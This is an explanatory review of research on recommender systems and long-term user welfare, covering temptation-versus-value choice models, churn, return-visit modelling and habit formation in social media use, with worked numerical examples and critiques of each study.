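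The long-term values of the two actions are close. When satisfaction is 0.5 and γ is 0.99, Choc brings in 4 now and Kale brings in 1. If the system then repeats two Kale and one Choc in either case, starting with Choc lowers later engagement by about 3.9. Kale is therefore better by about 0.9, out of a total of roughly 280. With γ at 0.95, the later reduction is about 2.8, and Choc is better by 0.2 out of roughly 50.

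Small errors in estimating satisfaction can easily hide differences of this size. When Mladenov and colleagues added noise to satisfaction and trained the system ten times, the estimated values of Choc and Kale were almost indistinguishable except at the highest levels of satisfaction, and the resulting policies were very poor. The problem may be even harder with real users. Mladenov and colleagues cite evidence that changes in ad quality alter people's tendency to click over months, and they estimate that a policy's influence can last 10,000 to 100,000 steps.

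Mladenov and colleagues' remedy is to make the system hold each action for several steps. The losses from a poor action then accumulate, which makes them easier to detect. In the example with γ = 0.99, five Kale in a row are better than five Choc by about 5.6, which is six times the difference for a single item. They call this "advantage amplification". In the best case in their simulations, holding actions for a few steps nearly doubled the policy's engagement.

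The drawback is that the system can't change course partway through. Mladenov and colleagues prove that holding actions for k steps loses at most 2kL/(1 − γ), where L is the most that an action's long-term value can change from one step to the next. The loss is small if users change slowly. A softer version penalizes switching slightly, so the system can still react to sudden events. In the simulations, this helped less than holding actions, and large penalties made the policy worse than having none. The system can hold an action without repeating an item, because the action can be a target for how much Kale to include.

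### When the average user does better and many users do worse

Users' tastes can also be unknown, and learning them may drive some users away. Keinan and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Churn-Aware Recommendation Planning under Aggregated Preference Feedback*, study a setting where the types of user are known but the current user's type is not. Users leave at the first recommendation they dislike, and the reward is the number of likes before then.

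In their example, half of the users are type A and half are type B. Type A users like category 1 with probability 0.95 and category 2 with probability 0.79. For type B, the probabilities are 0.10 and 0.81. If a user likes each recommendation with probability q, they give q/(1 − q) likes on average before leaving.

| Policy | Type A | Type B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always category 2 | 3.8 | 4.3 | 4.0 |
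| Always category 1 | 19.0 | 0.1 | 9.6 |
| Each type's favourite, if the system knew the type | 19.0 | 4.3 | 11.6 |

A system that looks only one step ahead shows category 2, which a random user likes 80% of the time, compared with 52.5% for category 1. But showing category 1 every time gives the highest average of any policy, given what the system knows. Keinan and Ben-Porat use this example to show how badly a short-sighted policy can do, and prove that the gap between such a policy and the best one can be arbitrarily large.

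But the higher average comes entirely from type A users. Type B users go from 4.3 likes to 0.1, and nine in ten of them leave after one recommendation. The longer horizon causes this, because over more recommendations the likes gained from type A's long sessions outweigh those lost from type B. If the system counts only the first eight recommendations, category 2 still has the higher average, and category 1 overtakes it at nine.

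The harm would also be hard to see in the platform's data, because almost everyone who remains after a few recommendations is of type A and likes 95% of what they see. De Pasquale and colleagues describe how such losses can lead to further losses. They simulate two groups of almost equal size, one of which is slightly less likely to receive recommendations. Users who receive none leave, and newcomers tend to resemble those who stayed, so the less-served group eventually shrinks to a small fraction of the platform's users. This is one reason to report results separately for each group.

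Assuming that users leave at the first dislike is harsh. If they tolerated a few bad recommendations, the system could try category 1 and switch to category 2 for those who disliked it. If they don't, the designer could look for ways to tell the types apart before the first recommendation, such as asking a question at sign-up, or could maximise likes from the worse-off type, which here means showing category 2. Cai and colleagues take a related precaution at Kuaishou by training separate policies for very active and less active users, because the active ones would otherwise dominate what the system learns.

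### Choosing the time step and the discount factor

A discount factor means little until the designer has chosen the step it applies to. Pinterest's system uses 0.75 per video, so its weights add up to 4 and it gives little weight to anything beyond the next few videos. In the example of types A and B, raising the discount factor from 0.75 to 0.9 would change the favoured category from 2 to 1.

Optimizing over even a short horizon can change what people do. In a test covering 40 million users, Ben Ayed and colleagues compared their policy with one that picked the video the user was most likely to save. Under their policy, users watched 8.9% more videos and saved 3.7% more, or about 5% fewer saves per video watched. The extra saves therefore came from people watching more, which may or may not have been good for them.

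Discounting at every request makes rewards in later sessions almost irrelevant. If a session has 20 requests and the discount factor is 0.95 per request, a reward five sessions away counts for 0.6% of its value. Cai and colleagues therefore discount only between sessions, which raises the figure to 77% with the same factor. In their simulation, raising the between-session factor from 0 to 0.9 shortened the average time to return from 2.00 to 1.96 days.

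Ie and colleagues instead discount rewards by elapsed time, because visits to YouTube's homepage can be minutes or weeks apart. A reward at time t₂ counts γ^((t₂ − t₁)/c) times as much as the same reward at time t₁, where c sets the time scale. With γ = 0.9 and c equal to one day, a reward a week from now counts 48% as much as the same reward today, regardless of how many visits happen in between.

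When users can leave for good, later rewards are less likely to arrive, so the risk of departure already acts as a kind of discount. In an earlier version of *Modeling Churn in Recommender Systems with Aggregated Preferences* (2025), Keinan and Ben-Porat calculate that if no user type likes any category with a probability above 0.95, planning 103 recommendations ahead comes within 0.1 likes of the best possible average.

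Longer time steps make distant effects easier to handle. For someone who sees 50 items a day, a discount factor of 0.99 per day is equivalent to about 0.9998 per item, which spreads the weight over about 5,000 item steps instead of 100 daily ones. But an action that lasts all day has to be something like a set of ranking weights or a target share of Kale, and the system can no longer separate the effects of individual items. It also can't respond to satiation that comes and goes within an hour, as it may with a song.

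Simply extending the horizon to a month or more is rarely practical, because the amount of data that reinforcement learning needs grows with the horizon. Mazoure and colleagues still plan one session at a time, but add a bonus at the end of each session for its estimated effect on future visits. They learn to estimate this effect separately, from past data. Spotify has planned over months by making a stronger assumption, described in *Impatient Bandits* (2025), that recommendations improve long-term satisfaction largely by starting listening habits with particular items, such as a podcast that someone returns to every week. Its system then needs to forecast only how strong each habit will become. This assumption leaves out effects that no single item causes, such as gradually growing tired of the whole service.

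## Model the pull between immediate appeal and lasting value

SlateQ separates an item's appeal from its long-term value, but measures that value as future engagement. A recommender meant to serve the user needs separate estimates of each item's immediate appeal and lasting value for each person. The platform observes neither, but researchers have proposed two ways to infer them: comparing what people choose with how they rate it, and measuring how soon people come back. Both go further than the session-length model of Kleinberg and colleagues, which gives the platform no estimate of an item's value.

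### A choice score with two parts

Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, assume that a user gives every available option a score and takes the option with the highest one:

choice score = λu + (1 − λ)v

Here u is the option's lasting value to this user and v is its immediate appeal. Anwar and colleagues call these enrichment and temptation. The weight λ varies between people, from 0 for someone who chooses purely by immediate appeal to 1 for someone who chooses purely by lasting value. One of the options is always something off the platform, such as going to bed or opening another app. The user gains the u of whichever option they choose, and v affects the choice but adds nothing to the gain.

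In this invented example, two users see the same three items and have the same outside option.

| Option | Lasting value u | Immediate appeal v | Score if λ = 0.7 | Score if λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 8 | 2 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| Drama | 6 | 5 | 5.7 | 5.3 |
| Clip | 3 | 9 | 4.8 | 7.2 |
| Outside option | 4 | 5 | 4.3 | 4.7 |

Suppose the platform shows one item at a time. A user with λ = 0.7 takes the documentary and gains 8. A user with λ = 0.3 chooses the outside option over the documentary and gains 4. If shown the drama instead, this second user would take it and gain 6, so the drama is the better recommendation for them even though the documentary has more lasting value.

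If the platform shows all three items together, the user with λ = 0.3 takes the clip and gains 3, which is less than if the platform showed nothing. The user with λ = 0.7 still takes the documentary. Someone in between loses the most from the longer slate. A user with λ = 0.5 takes the documentary and gains 8 when it is the only item on offer, but takes the clip from the full slate and gains 3.

Anwar and colleagues point out that adding one item can do unlimited harm in this model if the item has enough appeal and little enough value. The mixed slates that Besbes and colleagues recommend avoid this danger only because users in their model always choose what is best for them. When users give in to temptation, a platform that varies its slates to learn their tastes also risks drawing them away from better choices.

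### Counting the value that people actually take

The objective that Anwar and colleagues propose is the total lasting value of everything the user consumes, on the platform or off it. This differs from recommending the items with the most lasting value, because a recommendation that the user ignores does them no good. For the user with λ = 0.3, three possible rules lead to three different items:

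| The platform shows the item with the highest | Item shown | What the user takes | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice score | Clip | Clip | 3 |
| Lasting value | Documentary | Outside option | 4 |
| Lasting value after the user's choice | Drama | Drama | 6 |

For the user with λ = 0.7, all three rules pick the documentary. The more elaborate objective therefore makes no difference to that user.

The platform does not know which outside option the user will have at a given moment, so it has to work with probabilities. If the user takes the item with probability P, and outside options have an average lasting value of ū, then:

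expected value = P·u + (1 − P)·ū = ū + P·(u − ū)

The best item to recommend is the one with the highest chance of being taken multiplied by its advantage over what the user would otherwise do. Anwar and colleagues assume that the choice scores of outside options follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ. The chance that the user takes an item with choice score C is then Φ((C − m)/σ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

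With m = 4.7, ū = 4 and σ = 1, the same user with λ = 0.3 takes the documentary 18% of the time, for an expected value of 4.7. They take the drama 73% of the time, for an expected value of 5.5. If σ is 2, the chance of taking the documentary rises to 33% and that of taking the drama falls to 62%, which makes the documentary slightly better, by 5.3 to 5.2. Recommending the item that the user would usually turn down makes more sense when the alternatives are less predictable.

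If every item on the platform is worth less than the user's alternatives, the advantage u − ū is negative and the platform should favour items that the user will probably decline. Anwar and colleagues give the example of a student who should be preparing for an exam. Their system might show the student an informational video about large language models instead of cat videos, because the student will probably decline it and go back to work. A company that earns money from viewing time seems unlikely to adopt this part of the objective unless something else made it do so.

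### Why planning ahead adds nothing in this model

Anwar and colleagues prove that a platform with this objective can ignore later rounds if it knows everything except which outside option will turn up. The best policy over any number of rounds is then "locally greedy". In each round, the platform shows the single item with the highest expected value for that round.

The user always takes the option with the highest choice score, so showing a slate has the same effect as showing only its highest-scoring item. The proof can therefore consider one item per round, and it proceeds by induction on the number of rounds. Suppose the greedy policy is best for T rounds, and consider a policy for T + 1 rounds that opens with some other item and is greedy afterwards. If the greedy policy would have reached that item later, moving it back to its place in the greedy order changes neither the probabilities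 nor the total. If the greedy policy would never have reached it, the platform can replace it with an item that the greedy policy ranks at least as high. In both cases the greedy policy does at least as well, so it is also best for T + 1 rounds.

In the example, if the outside option is the same in both rounds, the user with λ = 0.3 gets 6 from the drama and 4 from the documentary, for a total of 10 in either order. The order matters only if the user leaves after one round, in which case they are better off having seen the drama.

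Swapping works because consuming an item removes it from the catalogue but doesn't otherwise change u, v, λ or the user's next outside options. The theorem would fail for a listener who tires of a song, or for a user whose satisfaction depends on how much Kale they have had recently. A platform where such effects are large could keep the choice score but would need to go back to planning over many steps.

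### Separating the two with ratings and choices

To use the model, a platform has to estimate u, v and λ. Anwar and colleagues use two kinds of record, the slates that users saw with the choices they made, and the ratings they gave afterwards. They assume that ratings combine the same two quantities as choices but give more weight to lasting value:

rating score = λ_F·u + (1 − λ_F)·v, with λ_F at least as large as λ

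If both weights are known, the two scores are enough to recover u and v. Suppose that λ is 0.3 and λ_F is 0.75. The documentary then has a choice score of 3.8 and a rating score of 6.5, and solving the two equations gives:

u = (0.7 × 6.5 − 0.25 × 3.8) / (0.75 − 0.3) = 8

The same method gives v = 2. The method divides by the difference between the two weights, so it depends on ratings and choices being clearly different. With the weights above, an error of 0.1 in the rating score changes the estimate of u by about 0.16. If λ_F were only 0.35, the same error would change the estimate by 1.4.

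In practice the platform doesn't know the weights either, and a choice shows only which option scored highest, so the estimator pools data from many users. It represents u and v with separate sets of short lists of numbers, like those ordinary recommenders use to predict clicks. One entry in each item's list captures its value or appeal to everyone, and the others capture individual tastes. The estimator adjusts the numbers to reduce a weighted sum of two errors. The first is the squared difference between predicted and actual ratings. The second is a penalty for each option the user passed over that the model scored above the one they took. If the model gives the clip 4.8 and the drama 5.7, and the user took the clip, the penalty is the difference, 0.9.

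Anwar and colleagues do not prove that this procedure finds the true weights, and it could not find them from a single user's data. In the example, assuming λ_F = 1 would give the documentary a lasting value of 6.5 and an appeal of about 2.6, which fit both scores as well as the true values do. Only patterns across many users and items can rule out such alternatives.

Outside options add another difficulty because the platform can see that a user went elsewhere but not what they did there. Anwar and colleagues estimate m and σ from past choices and suggest short surveys asking users how worthwhile their time off the platform was. Their simple formula for expected value depends on the assumption that an outside option's choice score is unrelated to its lasting value, which is awkward because lasting value is one of the two parts of that score.

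### How the method does in simulation

Anwar and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 simulated users, 250 items and 100 outside options. The users' λ clustered around 0.25 and their λ_F around 0.75. After 25 rounds of random recommendations, each policy chose slates of 15 items for 50 more rounds. They measured success by the total lasting value users gained, including from outside options.

In one scenario, the platform's items were better for users than the alternatives but less tempting. Platform items had an average lasting value of 10 and an average appeal of 0, while outside options averaged −5 and about 11.7. For a user with λ = 0.25, the average choice score was therefore 2.5 for platform items and 7.5 for outside options. Policies that ranked items by ratings or by lasting value did poorly because users ignored the recommendations and chose worse options elsewhere. Ranking by clicks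 or by appeal did better just by keeping users on the platform. The proposed policy did best by choosing items that were tempting enough to compete and still worthwhile. Anwar and colleagues compare this to offering *MythBusters*, a popular science programme, to someone who might otherwise gamble online.

In another scenario, the outside options were more valuable, and ranking by ratings or clicks did harm by keeping users from them. The proposed policy again performed best. It also outperformed the other four when it had to estimate users' parameters from past data, and when value and appeal followed skewed rather than normal distributions. Anwar and colleagues report these results in bar charts without the values, so the size of the advantage is hard to state.

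The simulation provides little evidence about users who differ widely in temptation. Anwar and colleagues chose a distribution in which about 95% of users have a λ between 0.13 and 0.37. It almost never includes a user like the one with λ = 0.7, who needs no help.

For a more realistic test, Anwar and colleagues used data from MovieLens, a film recommendation site whose public dataset holds 32 million ratings of about 87,500 films by about 201,000 users. The dataset doesn't record what the site recommended or what users passed over, so the researchers had to reconstruct those choices. They sampled users and films, treated each of 25 ratings per user as one round of viewing, and filled in each round's slate with what a ratings-based recommender would have shown. They counted a rating for a film outside the sample as an outside option. They then estimated the model from these reconstructed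 choices and simulated 50 rounds of viewing, in which their policy beat ranking by ratings and ranking by clicks.

This test is weaker than it sounds because the simulated viewers behave exactly as the estimated model describes and the policy knows their parameters. The theorem already guarantees that the greedy policy is best under those conditions when it shows one item at a time. The result shows that the three policies differ for tastes estimated from real ratings, but it is not evidence that real viewers choose as the model describes.

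### Are ratings more reflective than choices?

The method depends on ratings giving more weight to lasting value than choices do. An experiment with news articles suggests that this is true for only some rating questions. Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, first asked 898 people how much they *actually* wanted to read certain articles and how much they would *ideally* want to read them. They trained a separate recommender to predict each answer. Then 6,488 new participants responded to 42 posts about articles, and each received a recommendation for one of ten other articles, chosen based on their actual preferences, based on their ideal preferences, or at random.

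The table compares the two personalised groups, using the 2,504 people for whom the recommenders would have picked different articles. All answers except the first are averages on a seven-point scale.

| Response | Article matched to actual preferences | Article matched to ideal preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Liked reading it | 4.12 | 3.77 |
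| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Likely to use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

Everyone had to read the recommended article whether or not they had chosen it, so these answers do not come only from people drawn to it. Liking and enjoyment, the measures closest to a star rating, moved in the same direction as choices, while feeling better off and that the time was well spent moved in the opposite direction.

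The weight λ_F therefore depends on both the person and the rating question. In the example with the documentary, drama and clip, the documentary gets the highest rating only if λ_F is above 0.6. Below about 0.57, the clip gets the highest rating, and it is also what a tempted user chooses. A platform using this method should ask users whether an item left them better off, or at least test that question against its usual star ratings.

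For MovieLens, Anwar and colleagues set λ_F to 1 for everyone, which treats ratings as a measure of lasting value alone. They reason that people go to MovieLens to rate films rather than watch them, so temptation should not affect the ratings. Rating a film does not involve the temptation to press play, but someone may still give five stars to a film that was fun and had no lasting value for them. If the true λ_F is 0.75 and the platform assumes 1, it will value the clip at 4.5 instead of 3 and wrongly conclude that the clip is better than an outside option worth 4.

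Ratings have other faults as a measure of value. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *You Know What You Will Like*, cite earlier findings that people mostly rate films they chose to watch, that the same person rates the same film differently at different times, and that seeing a predicted rating pulls a person's own rating towards it. *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023) adds that ratings are also affected by the rater's mood and the time between consuming an item and rating it. A designer might make use of this delay, because people who rate an item a week later may know better what they gained from it, though they may also have forgotten it.

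In Chen and colleagues' own study, MovieLens asked members how they expected to rate films they had not seen. In the 551 cases where a member later rated the film, the guesses had a correlation of 0.69 with the ratings, compared with 0.34 for the site's own predictions and at most 0.59 for recommenders that Chen and colleagues trained on the site's data. People evidently know things about their own tastes that their records do not contain. However, members ignored 98.8% of the prompts. A guess about a star rating also mixes appeal with value, as the rating itself does, so a platform looking for lasting value would again do better to ask people whether they expect to be glad they watched.

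Khambatta and colleagues also found that people enjoyed the articles matched to their actual preferences more. The model of Anwar and colleagues counts that enjoyment as a gain only if the designer includes it in u, and no estimator can settle whether to include it. Anwar and colleagues argue that their system is not paternalistic, because it imposes no values from outside and any recommender must serve either the self that plans or the self that gives in. They suggest letting people choose at the start between their system and one built for engagement, and they expect people to choose theirs because the planning self would be deciding. But someone who opens an app after a long day to laugh at clips may have planned to do that.

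### Reading value from return visits

Few users answer questions, but a system can observe whether each user returns. *System-2 Recommenders* (Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues, 2024) proposes inferring lasting value from the timing of return visits. The idea is that an appealing session makes a user likely to return soon, but this effect fades quickly, whereas a valuable session has a smaller effect that lasts much longer.

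They describe visits with a Hawkes process, a statistical model in which each event temporarily raises the rate of further events. Seismologists use such models for aftershocks. The rate of visits at time t is:

r(t) = μ + Σ [α₁β₁e^(−β₁(t − t′)) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂(t − t′))]

The sum runs over all the user's past visits, and t′ is the time of each one. The base rate of visits that would have happened anyway is μ. For each past visit, α₁ is the expected number of further visits that its immediate appeal triggers directly, and β₁ is how fast this effect fades. α₂ and β₂ are the corresponding quantities for lasting value. Agarwal and colleagues assume that β₂ is smaller than β₁, so the effect of lasting value fades more slowly.

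The content of a visit determines α₁ and α₂. Each item has a known list of numbers describing it, and the platform averages the lists of the items in the visit. Each user has two unknown lists, one for what appeals to them and one for what they value. The closer the visit's average is to one of the user's lists, the larger the corresponding α. Each α lies between 0 and 0.5, which prevents visits from multiplying without limit.

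Suppose β₁ = 4 and β₂ = 1. One user has just watched clips, with α₁ = 0.4 and α₂ = 0.1. Another has just watched a documentary, with α₁ = 0.1 and α₂ = 0.4. The table gives the extra rate of visits each session causes.

| Time since the visit | After the clips | After the documentary |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.70 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Extra visits in total | 0.5 | 0.5 |

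Both sessions lead directly to half a visit on average, so a platform that only counted return visits would rate them equally. However, the clips have the stronger effect at first, while the documentary does from about 0.46 time units after the session onwards.

Once the platform has estimated what a user values, it ranks items by how well they match those values and ignores what appeals to the user. This maximises the value of a session but not necessarily the total over time. Agarwal and colleagues note that an item with good value and good appeal might be better than one with the best value and little appeal, because it brings the user back sooner. The platform might also alternate between valuable and appealing sessions, which resembles the mixed pattern of Choc and Kale. Every extra visit counts as a gain here because the model contains no outside options. Anwar and colleagues would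 count a visit as a loss if the user had something better to do.

### Why the timing is enough, in principle

Agarwal and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, only one set of parameters can produce a given pattern of visits. The argument has two steps:

1. After a session, the extra rate of visits is the sum of two exponential curves. On a logarithmic scale a single exponential is a straight line, but the sum of two is a curve that starts steep and flattens out. The steep part reflects β₁ and the flat part β₂. An old theorem about mixtures of exponentials guarantees that no other pair of curves has exactly the same sum, as long as β₁ and β₂ differ.
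2. With the decay rates known, the two effects of each session depend on its content in a simple linear way. If the user's sessions cover enough different kinds of content, only one list for appeal and one for value fit all of them, as in ordinary linear regression.

Agarwal and colleagues also prove that maximum likelihood estimates, the parameter values that make the observed visits most probable, approach the true values as the data grow.

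The condition that a session's content must not depend on when the user visited before is a poor match for working recommenders, because most platforms choose content using the user's history. Randomness unrelated to past visits is acceptable, so a platform could meet the condition by filling some sessions with randomly chosen items and estimating from those sessions.

The proof shows that a platform can separate a fast effect from a slow one. Identifying the fast effect as appeal and the slow one as value depends on the assumption about β₁ and β₂, which the proof doesn't establish.

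### Experiments with simulated visits

Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on visits they generated from their own model, with one simulated user, 1,000 items, and lists of ten numbers. The decay rates were β₁ = 4 for appeal and β₂ = 1 for value. If the unit of time is a day, the effect of appeal halves every 4 hours, and even the more lasting effect of value halves every 17 hours.

With enough data, the estimates came close to the true parameters. They were poor when the two decay rates were equal, because the two effects then look the same. They improved steadily as β₁ rose to about 4. This experiment used 1,024 samples of 1,000 sessions each, or about a million visits. Someone who opened an app 20 times a day would need 140 years to produce as many. Agarwal and colleagues suggest pooling data from users who behave alike, but this assumes that those users also respond alike to appeal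 and value, and the platform is trying to learn how they respond.

In two further experiments, Agarwal and colleagues compared ranking by estimated value with ranking by the sum of appeal and value, which stood for engagement. They measured value by α₂, which has a maximum of 0.5. Ranking by estimated value reached this maximum throughout. Ranking by engagement also did well when the user was drawn to the things they valued, but its α₂ dropped to almost half its earlier level as soon as what appealed to the user conflicted slightly with what they valued. An item unrelated to what the user values scores 0.25, so ranking by engagement then served the user's goals no better than recommending unrelated items.

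The drop is so sudden partly because of how the simulation was set up. The simulated items cluster around ten distinct types, so a small change in tastes can switch all of the top ten items from one type to another. The decline would probably be more gradual in a catalogue with many items that are both appealing and valuable. The final experiment varied the share of items in the catalogue that matched what the user valued. Ranking by engagement gave very little value when that share was low and more as it rose. This suggests that the method matters most on platforms where worthwhile items are scarce.

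### Do people come back because they gained something?

Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that they do not model long-term addictive use, in which people may return regardless of their experience. They expect that, on average, return visits are a better guide than engagement, and they cite research that found a positive correlation between usefulness and long-term retention. Khambatta and colleagues' experiment offers some support. People who received articles matched to their ideal preferences said they were more likely to use the service again, even though fewer of them had chosen to read the article. But the difference was only 0.18 points, about a quarter of the difference in how much better off they felt, and it reflects people's stated intentions after a single article.

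The evidence is stronger that some lasting return is habit. Allcott and colleagues found that use stayed lower for weeks after their payments stopped. If past use raises later use in this way, and appealing content produces much of that use, then appeal also has a slow effect. The estimator would include this effect in the slow component and count it as lasting value. The platform would then recommend more of whatever forms habits, with more confidence than if it had counted clicks.

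*Recommended Selves* (2026) objects more broadly to systems that learn from behaviour, arguing that behavioural signals are a poor guide to second-order desires, meaning what people want to want. The objection applies to return visits as well as clicks, because both are behavioural signals. In a log of visits, someone who opens an app every evening but wishes they didn't looks the same as someone who is glad to be there.

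The opposite mistake is also possible, because people can stay away for reasons unrelated to poor value. In the model from *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022), satisfying items raise the rate of visits, but extended use reduces interest, so a user who has consumed too much good content visits less for a while. In the model of Agarwal and colleagues, a session can never reduce later visits, so their estimator would have to treat this lull as a sign that recent content had little value. Similarly, people stop visiting a jobs site once it has helped them find a job.

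Routines cause further errors. Someone who opens an app on the train every morning returns at intervals that have little to do with yesterday's content. The basic model has a constant base rate, so it may attribute these visits to past sessions. Agarwal and colleagues suggest letting the base rate vary with the time of day or the season. This deals with routines that many users share, but a personal routine is harder to separate from the effect of content.

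To check the labels directly, a platform could vary content at random for a small group of users, estimate each person's two lists from their visits, and ask the same people which sessions left them better off. If the slow component predicts which sessions they say left them better off and the fast one does not, the platform has some reason to treat lasting return as a sign of value. If the slow component predicts which sessions people wish they had skipped, it probably reflects habit.

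## Model habit and compulsive use as learning by the user

The models of temptation and return visits treat a person's tastes and self-control as fixed. If using an app builds habits, the designer needs a model in which the user learns. Such a model could explain how closing an app becomes hard for someone who once did it easily, and could help the designer look for policies that prevent this.

### Likes and the pace of posting

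The best evidence that people learn from rewards on social media comes from posting, where likes are a visible reward. Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021), in *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, analysed about a million posts by 4,168 people. About half used Instagram, and the rest used forums about men's fashion, women's fashion or gardening.

Their model adapts a theory of how fast rats press a lever for food. Posting again quickly takes effort, but waiting means going without likes. A simple cost with both properties is:

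cost of waiting time τ between posts = C/τ + R̄τ

Here C is how much the effort bothers the person, and R̄ is the average reward per day they have come to expect. The person does best in the model by waiting τ = √(C/R̄) days between posts. With C = 4 and R̄ = 1, they post every two days. If R̄ rises to 4, they post every day. People in the model adjust their pace and their estimate of R̄ after each post, according to whether the reward was better or worse than expected, rather than solving this equation.

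Lindström and colleagues fitted a learning rate, a starting pace and a value of C to each person. They compared this learning model with one in which people post at a constant average pace regardless of the likes they get. The learning model did better for about 70% of the Instagram users, and it also did better on the three forums. Instagram users waited about 18% (8 hours) less between posts when their expected reward was high than when it was low. On the forums, the difference ranged from 8% to 18%.

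Records like these can't fully establish cause, since someone on holiday may both post more and take more popular pictures. The researchers therefore ran an experiment in which 176 people posted memes for 25 minutes and received likes that appeared to come from other participants. Halfway through, the average number of likes rose or fell. People waited 10.9% longer between posts when likes were scarce.

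A cluster analysis of the fitted parameters divided people into four groups. One group learned so slowly that likes barely affected them, and the constant-pace model described them better. The other three groups responded to likes, but for different reasons. In one, people found posting easy and learned at an average rate, while in another they found it harder but learned faster. Lindström and colleagues suggest that a platform could make posting more effortful for people who find it unusually easy.

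### Adding repetition to reward learning

People may also keep posting at their usual pace out of habit. Turner, Gunschera and colleagues (2026), in *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media*, tested this with 684,943 posts by 2,696 Twitter users. They explored the data of 1,138 users, registered their analysis plan publicly, and then repeated the analysis on the other 1,558.

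The comparison covered seven models. In two, the pace of posting stays constant or drifts regardless of likes. In a third, people repeat their recent average pace. Two more use only reward learning, and the last two combine it with repetition, using a habit weight to set how much repetition counts. Suppose someone has recently posted every 48 hours, but reward learning from recent likes would give a post every 24 hours. With a habit weight of 0.75, the combined model predicts an average gap of 42 hours.

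The combined models fitted best in both samples, and they also beat the model of Lindström and colleagues. Turner and colleagues then checked whether simulated users from each model posted again sooner after getting more likes than expected, a basic sign of reward learning. In the real data, the coefficient for this effect was −0.031. Models without reward learning gave values close to zero, which rules them out. The combined models gave −0.011 and −0.016, and pure reward learning gave −0.050 and −0.041. So the combined models are the best of the seven, but they underestimate how strongly people respond to likes.

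Frequent posters, older people and men had higher habit weights, but these relationships are weak. Posting frequency explains about 1% of the variation in habit weight and age about 0.4%, so neither is useful for predicting an individual's habit weight. Turner and colleagues found no relationship between habit weight and well-being.

Both studies describe posting, whereas a recommender mostly affects viewing. Turner and colleagues suggest that their model could also describe scrolling, but a platform would then need another measure of how rewarding each item was, because users don't receive likes for scrolling. Neither study included planning, so although both support the idea that users learn from rewards, they don't test whether heavy users have stopped thinking ahead.

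### When habit outweighs planning

Livella, Bolis and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives*, simulate users who both plan and form habits. They use "habit" to mean model-free learning, in which people repeat whatever has been rewarding, and the rest of this section does the same. Turner and colleagues use the word for repetition regardless of reward.

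A simulated user scores each action twice, once by planning and once by habit, and combines the two scores:

Q = βQ(planning) + (1 − β)Q(habit)

The weight β runs from 0 for pure habit to 1 for pure planning. For example, a hypothetical user is deciding whether to keep scrolling.

| Action | Planning score | Habit score | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scroll | −2 | 3 | 3 − 5β |
| Stop | 2 | 0 | 2β |

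The user stops only if 2β is greater than 3 − 5β, which means that β must exceed 3/7, or about 0.43.

The formula resembles the choice score of Anwar and colleagues, with β in place of λ, except that the habit score changes with experience. Suppose the habit score for scrolling starts at 0, each session gives an immediate reward of 4, and the score moves a tenth of the remaining distance to 4 each time. A user with β = 0.3 opens the app occasionally because friends send links. After five sessions the habit score is 1.6 and the user still prefers to stop, but after six it is 1.9 and the user prefers to scroll. The score passes 3 after 14 sessions and eventually approaches 4, at which point anyone with β below 0.5 keeps scrolling.

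This user has formed a habit, but their β is unchanged and they still know that scrolling is the worse choice. A platform that looked only at behaviour might wrongly conclude that the user had become more impulsive or had come to value the content more.

### A recommender that also sends people away

The simulated users of Livella and colleagues live in a small world with five kinds of state:

- In healthy states, the user is physically and psychologically well.
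- Neutral states have no immediate effect, good or bad.
- Recommender states represent social media use, which can be short or long.
- Aftereffect states represent the costs of overuse.
- Balanced states allow short use with limited penalties.

At each step the user can pursue well-being, wait, or take an action that Livella and colleagues call "drug", which may lead to penalties. Short use can turn into long use, in some cases with a probability of 50%, and long use can lead to aftereffects. The user can also leave long use before the aftereffects begin. The recommender acts only when the user is in certain states, so its reward depends on whether the user enters them.

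Livella and colleagues vary β and also simulate three populations. Most content is highly addictive for users in the first, most is not in the second, and the third has a mix. The populations therefore differ in how users respond to content, separately from how much they plan.

The proposed recommender has two modules. The PutIn module receives a reward of +1 when the user accepts a recommendation and −1 when the user rejects it. The PutOut module receives +1 when the user avoids content and −1 when the user prolongs use. Each module keeps a running average of the rewards for each option, with more weight on recent ones. In the basic version the modules learn separately, while in the paired version both learn from every interaction. Livella and colleagues compare both versions with a baseline of two PutIn modules, which optimizes only for engagement.

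Each type of user was simulated in 200 runs of 100,000 steps, and behaviour was classified in blocks of 200 steps. With the baseline, users for whom most content was addictive mostly ended up in addictive patterns, while those for whom most content was not addictive gradually left the platform. Few users of any kind settled into a balance of social media and healthier activities.

Adding the PutOut module led to more balanced use, but over time many users left. The balance was more stable when the PutIn module learned slowly, which gave the PutOut module time to learn to prevent long sessions. Paired training made the balance even more stable and substantially reduced addictive patterns across the populations. The advantage remained when the recommender had 16 options instead of 4. Livella and colleagues state that paired training achieved these improvements without sacrificing engagement,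 but their short paper describes the results in words, so it is hard to judge how large the benefits were. They also mention that addiction persisted under difficult conditions.

The departures are a concern because a platform can't survive without users, but leaving may be the best result for the user. Some users leave the baseline platform because its content doesn't grip them, and the same paper describes their strategy as healthier. Leaving would be a loss to someone who uses the platform to keep in touch with friends, but the simulation doesn't include social contact.

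The simulation also can't show that long sessions are harmful, because the aftereffects are built into it. The PutOut module doesn't distinguish an evening of lectures from an evening of clips. It gets a point whenever the user avoids content, so it could score well by recommending things that nobody wants. On a real platform, the designer would have to decide what session length is too long for which users.

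### Addiction as a stock of past watching

Economists have a different model, in which an addict plans perfectly well. In the theory of rational addiction, past consumption builds up a stock S that changes how much the person enjoys consuming more:

next S = (1 − δ)S + C

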